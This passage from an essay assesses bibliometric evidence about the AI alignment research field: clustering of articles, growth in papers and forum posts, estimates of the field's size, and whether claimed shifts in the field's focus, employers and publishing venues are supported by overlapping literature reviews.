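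They first ran each title and abstract through SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. SPECTER turned the text into a list of 768 numbers, and articles on similar subjects should get similar lists. They then used a method called *k*-means, which divides the articles into *k* clusters so as to make this total as small as possible:

total = Σ (distance from each article to the centre of its cluster)²

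The centre of a cluster is the average of its articles' lists. Adding clusters always allows a smaller total, so a researcher has to decide when to stop. Kirchner and colleagues plotted the total for different values of *k*, looked for the "elbow" after which another cluster reduces the total much less, and settled on five clusters.

The software did not name the clusters. The researchers skimmed the articles, considered what the most prolific authors usually wrote about, and suggested these labels:

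| Cluster | Subject |
|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, typically trained by reinforcement learning |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork, including much of what others call agent foundations |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as large language models |
| AI governance | Political, economic, military and ethical aspects of the arrival of advanced AI |
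| Value alignment | Finding out what people want and keeping AI from acting against it |

Each of the five clusters had its own leading authors, though Stuart Armstrong wrote a lot in all of them. Most of the field's early and influential work was in the alignment foundations cluster, which was also the most isolated from research on agents and tools. Its articles appeared mainly on the Alignment Forum, and a few people wrote a large share of them.

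Kirchner and colleagues measured this last property with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if everyone has written the same number of articles and approaches 1 if one person out of many has written them all. If three researchers have written 1, 1 and 10 articles, the coefficient is 0.5. The alignment foundations cluster had the highest coefficient of the five.

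The clusters are less objective than the method makes them sound. Forum posts and academic abstracts are written differently even when they cover the same subject, and the researchers acknowledged that such differences affected the results. One commenter noted that the main axis of their two-dimensional map seemed to run from academic papers to forum posts, and asked whether reducing everything to two dimensions had lost important information. The researchers replied that they had used the map only for display and had clustered the full lists of 768 numbers. That answers the second concern, but the full lists would still reflect style as well as subject. The alignment foundations cluster may have been separated from the others partly by the way people write on the Alignment Forum.

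The cluster sizes should also be treated as approximate, because they add up to 3,201 articles, 356 more than the two sources supplied.

### Growth, and a decline that was not real

The number of articles on the Alignment Forum rose quickly in the years up to 2022. The number of alignment papers on arXiv at first seemed to fall, which surprised the researchers. They suspected that this was due to how they had collected the papers. They had started from Riedel and Deibel's database and added papers from other bibliographies, and many of these lists had not been updated since 2020 or earlier.

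To find what was missing, they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite. They ran it on everything in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, giving each paper a score between 0 and 1. After looking at the scores of Alignment Forum posts and skimming some of the papers, they kept every paper that scored at least 0.75. Including the new papers turned the decline into a rapid rise.

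The correction convincingly explains the decline, since a list from 2020 would not contain papers from 2021. The size of the rise is less certain, because AI research as a whole was growing and a classifier with a constant error rate makes more mistakes when there are more papers. If the category contained 10,000 irrelevant papers in one year and 20,000 a few years later, and 1% of them scored above the threshold each time, the classifier would wrongly label 100 more papers as alignment research in the later year, even if the amount of alignment research had not changed.

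The new papers also filled some of the space on the map between alignment foundations and agent alignment. The theorists had therefore looked isolated partly because these papers were missing, though the researchers still thought that work on foundations was poorly connected to applied work.

### How large the field was

Estimates of the total depend heavily on what the compiler counted. Riedel and Deibel found 92 technical papers in traditional formats for 2019. Adding web content brings this to 217 on the most generous reading of their figures, less than half of the roughly 500 articles Shah chose from for about the same period. Shah's figure includes forecasting and some work from 2018, which theirs does not, but it omits most research on several large subjects, such as interpretability and adversarial examples. Including all of that research would make the total much larger.

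The number of people working on alignment is no easier to estimate. Early guesses ranged from 50 to 200. By comparison, 15,920 different people submitted papers in 2019 to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Two hundred people would be a little over 1% of that, and some of them worked on policy and would rarely submit papers to such a conference. Even on a loose count, the people who thought of themselves as working on alignment were a tiny minority of AI researchers.

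Counts by project show more clearly how small the individual efforts were. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* lists the equivalent of about two full-time people studying "natural abstractions", a line of work that began around August 2019. It lists four to six people on Team Shard, which began in the spring of 2022 and studied how training shapes a system's values, and about ten on a single project on truthful AI. These figures can't be added up, because some are full-time equivalents and others count people who may have worked on several things. But they show why trends in this field are fragile, since the natural abstractions work would lose about half its staff if one person left.

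### From agent foundations to machine learning

Many people believe that alignment research moved from MIRI's kind of mathematics towards machine learning. The computer analysis seems to support this, since alignment foundations made up much of the early work and a smaller share of later work.

But the early articles in that analysis were Alignment Forum posts that came from MIRI's forum, where most machine learning was off topic. Because the later articles came from a site open to other approaches, the collection would show a shift away from agent foundations even if researchers had not changed how they divided their time.

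Larks's tags also fit the claimed trend, with five entries on agent foundations in 2021 and 16 on interpretability, value learning and inverse reinforcement learning. But a single year cannot show a change, and MIRI had stopped publishing most of its results three years earlier. Only one of the five agent foundations entries came from MIRI. Two others were posts by Alex Turner and John Wentworth, whom Larks listed outside any organisation, so by then the subject no longer depended on one institute.

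Neither of the other records could have shown the shift. Riedel and Deibel put theorems and experiments in the same technical class. Shah's review covers too short a period, and he often skipped agent foundations.

The best evidence for the trend is that Redwood Research and Anthropic, both founded in 2021, worked on machine learning systems, while no new organisation of comparable size took up agent foundations. The share of researchers working on agent foundations therefore probably fell, though none of the records shows a fall in their number.

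### From non-profits to companies

Larks concluded in 2021 that companies were doing more and more of the best work, and named DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Larks had also named Redwood, but removed it after a reader pointed out that it was not part of a company, explaining that an earlier draft had been about well-funded groups in general.

The review's own entries give the conclusion little support. Of the 110 entries, OpenAI and DeepMind have three each, and Anthropic has none because its first publication came out a day too late. DeepMind's three are about AI capabilities, rude language and theories of justice, and Larks tagged none of them as technical safety research. Of the five papers Larks called excellent, one came from a company.

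Larks filed joint papers under the first author's organisation, which hides some of the companies' work. Researchers from the three companies co-wrote eight more entries, including the imitation learning paper that Larks admired. This raises the total to 14, or about one in eight. OpenAI had also become more selective about what it published. Still, the counts don't show that the companies' share was rising.

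Larks may have been thinking more of people than of papers. Shah had gone from CHAI to DeepMind. The Centre for the Governance of AI separated from FHI in 2021 partly so that its founder, Allan Dafoe, could take a job at DeepMind. But not all the movement was towards companies. Former OpenAI staff founded two organisations in 2021. Anthropic was a company, but Christiano's was a non-profit, as was Redwood.

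Riedel and Deibel ranked DeepMind and OpenAI among the four largest producers of technical safety papers, but published no yearly figures by organisation that would show whether the companies' share grew. Kirchner and colleagues grouped articles by subject, source and author, but not by employer.

Larks was probably right that good researchers were increasingly joining companies with plenty of money, but this was an informed impression, and the six reviews contain no measurement of it.

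### From papers to posts

Researchers were writing more posts, but there is no good evidence that they wrote them instead of papers. The case for such a shift looked strongest when the number of papers seemed to be falling, but once Kirchner and colleagues added the missing papers, both papers and posts were increasing.

Forum posts had become important by the end of the period. Of Larks's 110 entries, 21 link to a post on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong or the EA Forum as the main source. The true proportion was higher, since Larks apologised for leaving out a lot of good work on the Alignment Forum for lack of time. In a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, about half the respondents said that the Alignment Forum, which did not exist in 2016, was the main place where they shared their research.

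The claim is also hard to reconcile with the supposed move away from agent foundations. Work on foundations appeared mainly as posts, while machine learning researchers could write for conferences. If the field had shifted from foundations to machine learning and nothing else had changed, posts would have become a smaller share of its output. Both trends can be true only if people in other subfields also began writing posts. Some did, including OpenAI's researchers, who reported a problem with their experiments on debate in a post, and Redwood, which described its first project in one. The records do not show how common this was.

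The launch of the Alignment Forum makes the comparison difficult, because researchers could now post ideas in public that they used to explain in emails or private documents. The number of posts would then rise even if the number of papers and the amount of research stayed the same.

### Shared sources

These records drew on one another too heavily to count as independent sources when they agree. Riedel and Deibel used Larks's reviews and Shah's spreadsheet, and Larks found papers through their database. Kirchner and colleagues then combined the database with Larks's 2021 review, the newsletter and a list by Victoria Krakovna, whom Shah had thanked for help with his review.

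Reusing references could also carry over mistakes. The database showed an apparent fall in papers in 2020, and so did the later computer analysis. The analysis did not independently confirm the fall, because the group behind it had taken many of its papers from the database. That group found the problem only by going back to arXiv. A doctoral student's paper that Riedel and Deibel had missed could also have been missing from the later collection, unless one of the other lists or the classifier picked it up.

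The people tracking the field also had personal connections. Ben Pace, one of the Alignment Forum's builders, suggested that Shah write the 2018–19 review. Shah then based much of his survey talk on it, so anyone who read the review and watched the talk got one person's view of the field twice. He also worked at CHAI, one of the organisations whose research he covered. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019) publicised an Alignment Forum post in which he and Ben Cottier mapped the field's main disagreements. Larks warmly recommended the newsletter to donors.

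Shah and Larks were both well informed, read each other's work and tried to cover the field, but they still chose very different sets of papers. Shah concentrated on technical alignment, with some attention to governance and to progress in AI generally. Larks started from a list of organisations and read whatever they had produced, including legal analysis and moral philosophy. Shah looked forward to the Larks review every year, and called the 2020 edition "a stark demonstration of how much work *doesn't* get covered" in his newsletter.

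Agreement between Shah and Larks is most informative where they had different reasons to look. For example, both covered work on learning human values, Shah because he studied it and Larks because CHAI was a candidate for donations. Where neither had a reason to look, as with verification research by academics outside the usual organisations, the fact that both left it out is hardly stronger evidence than if only one had.
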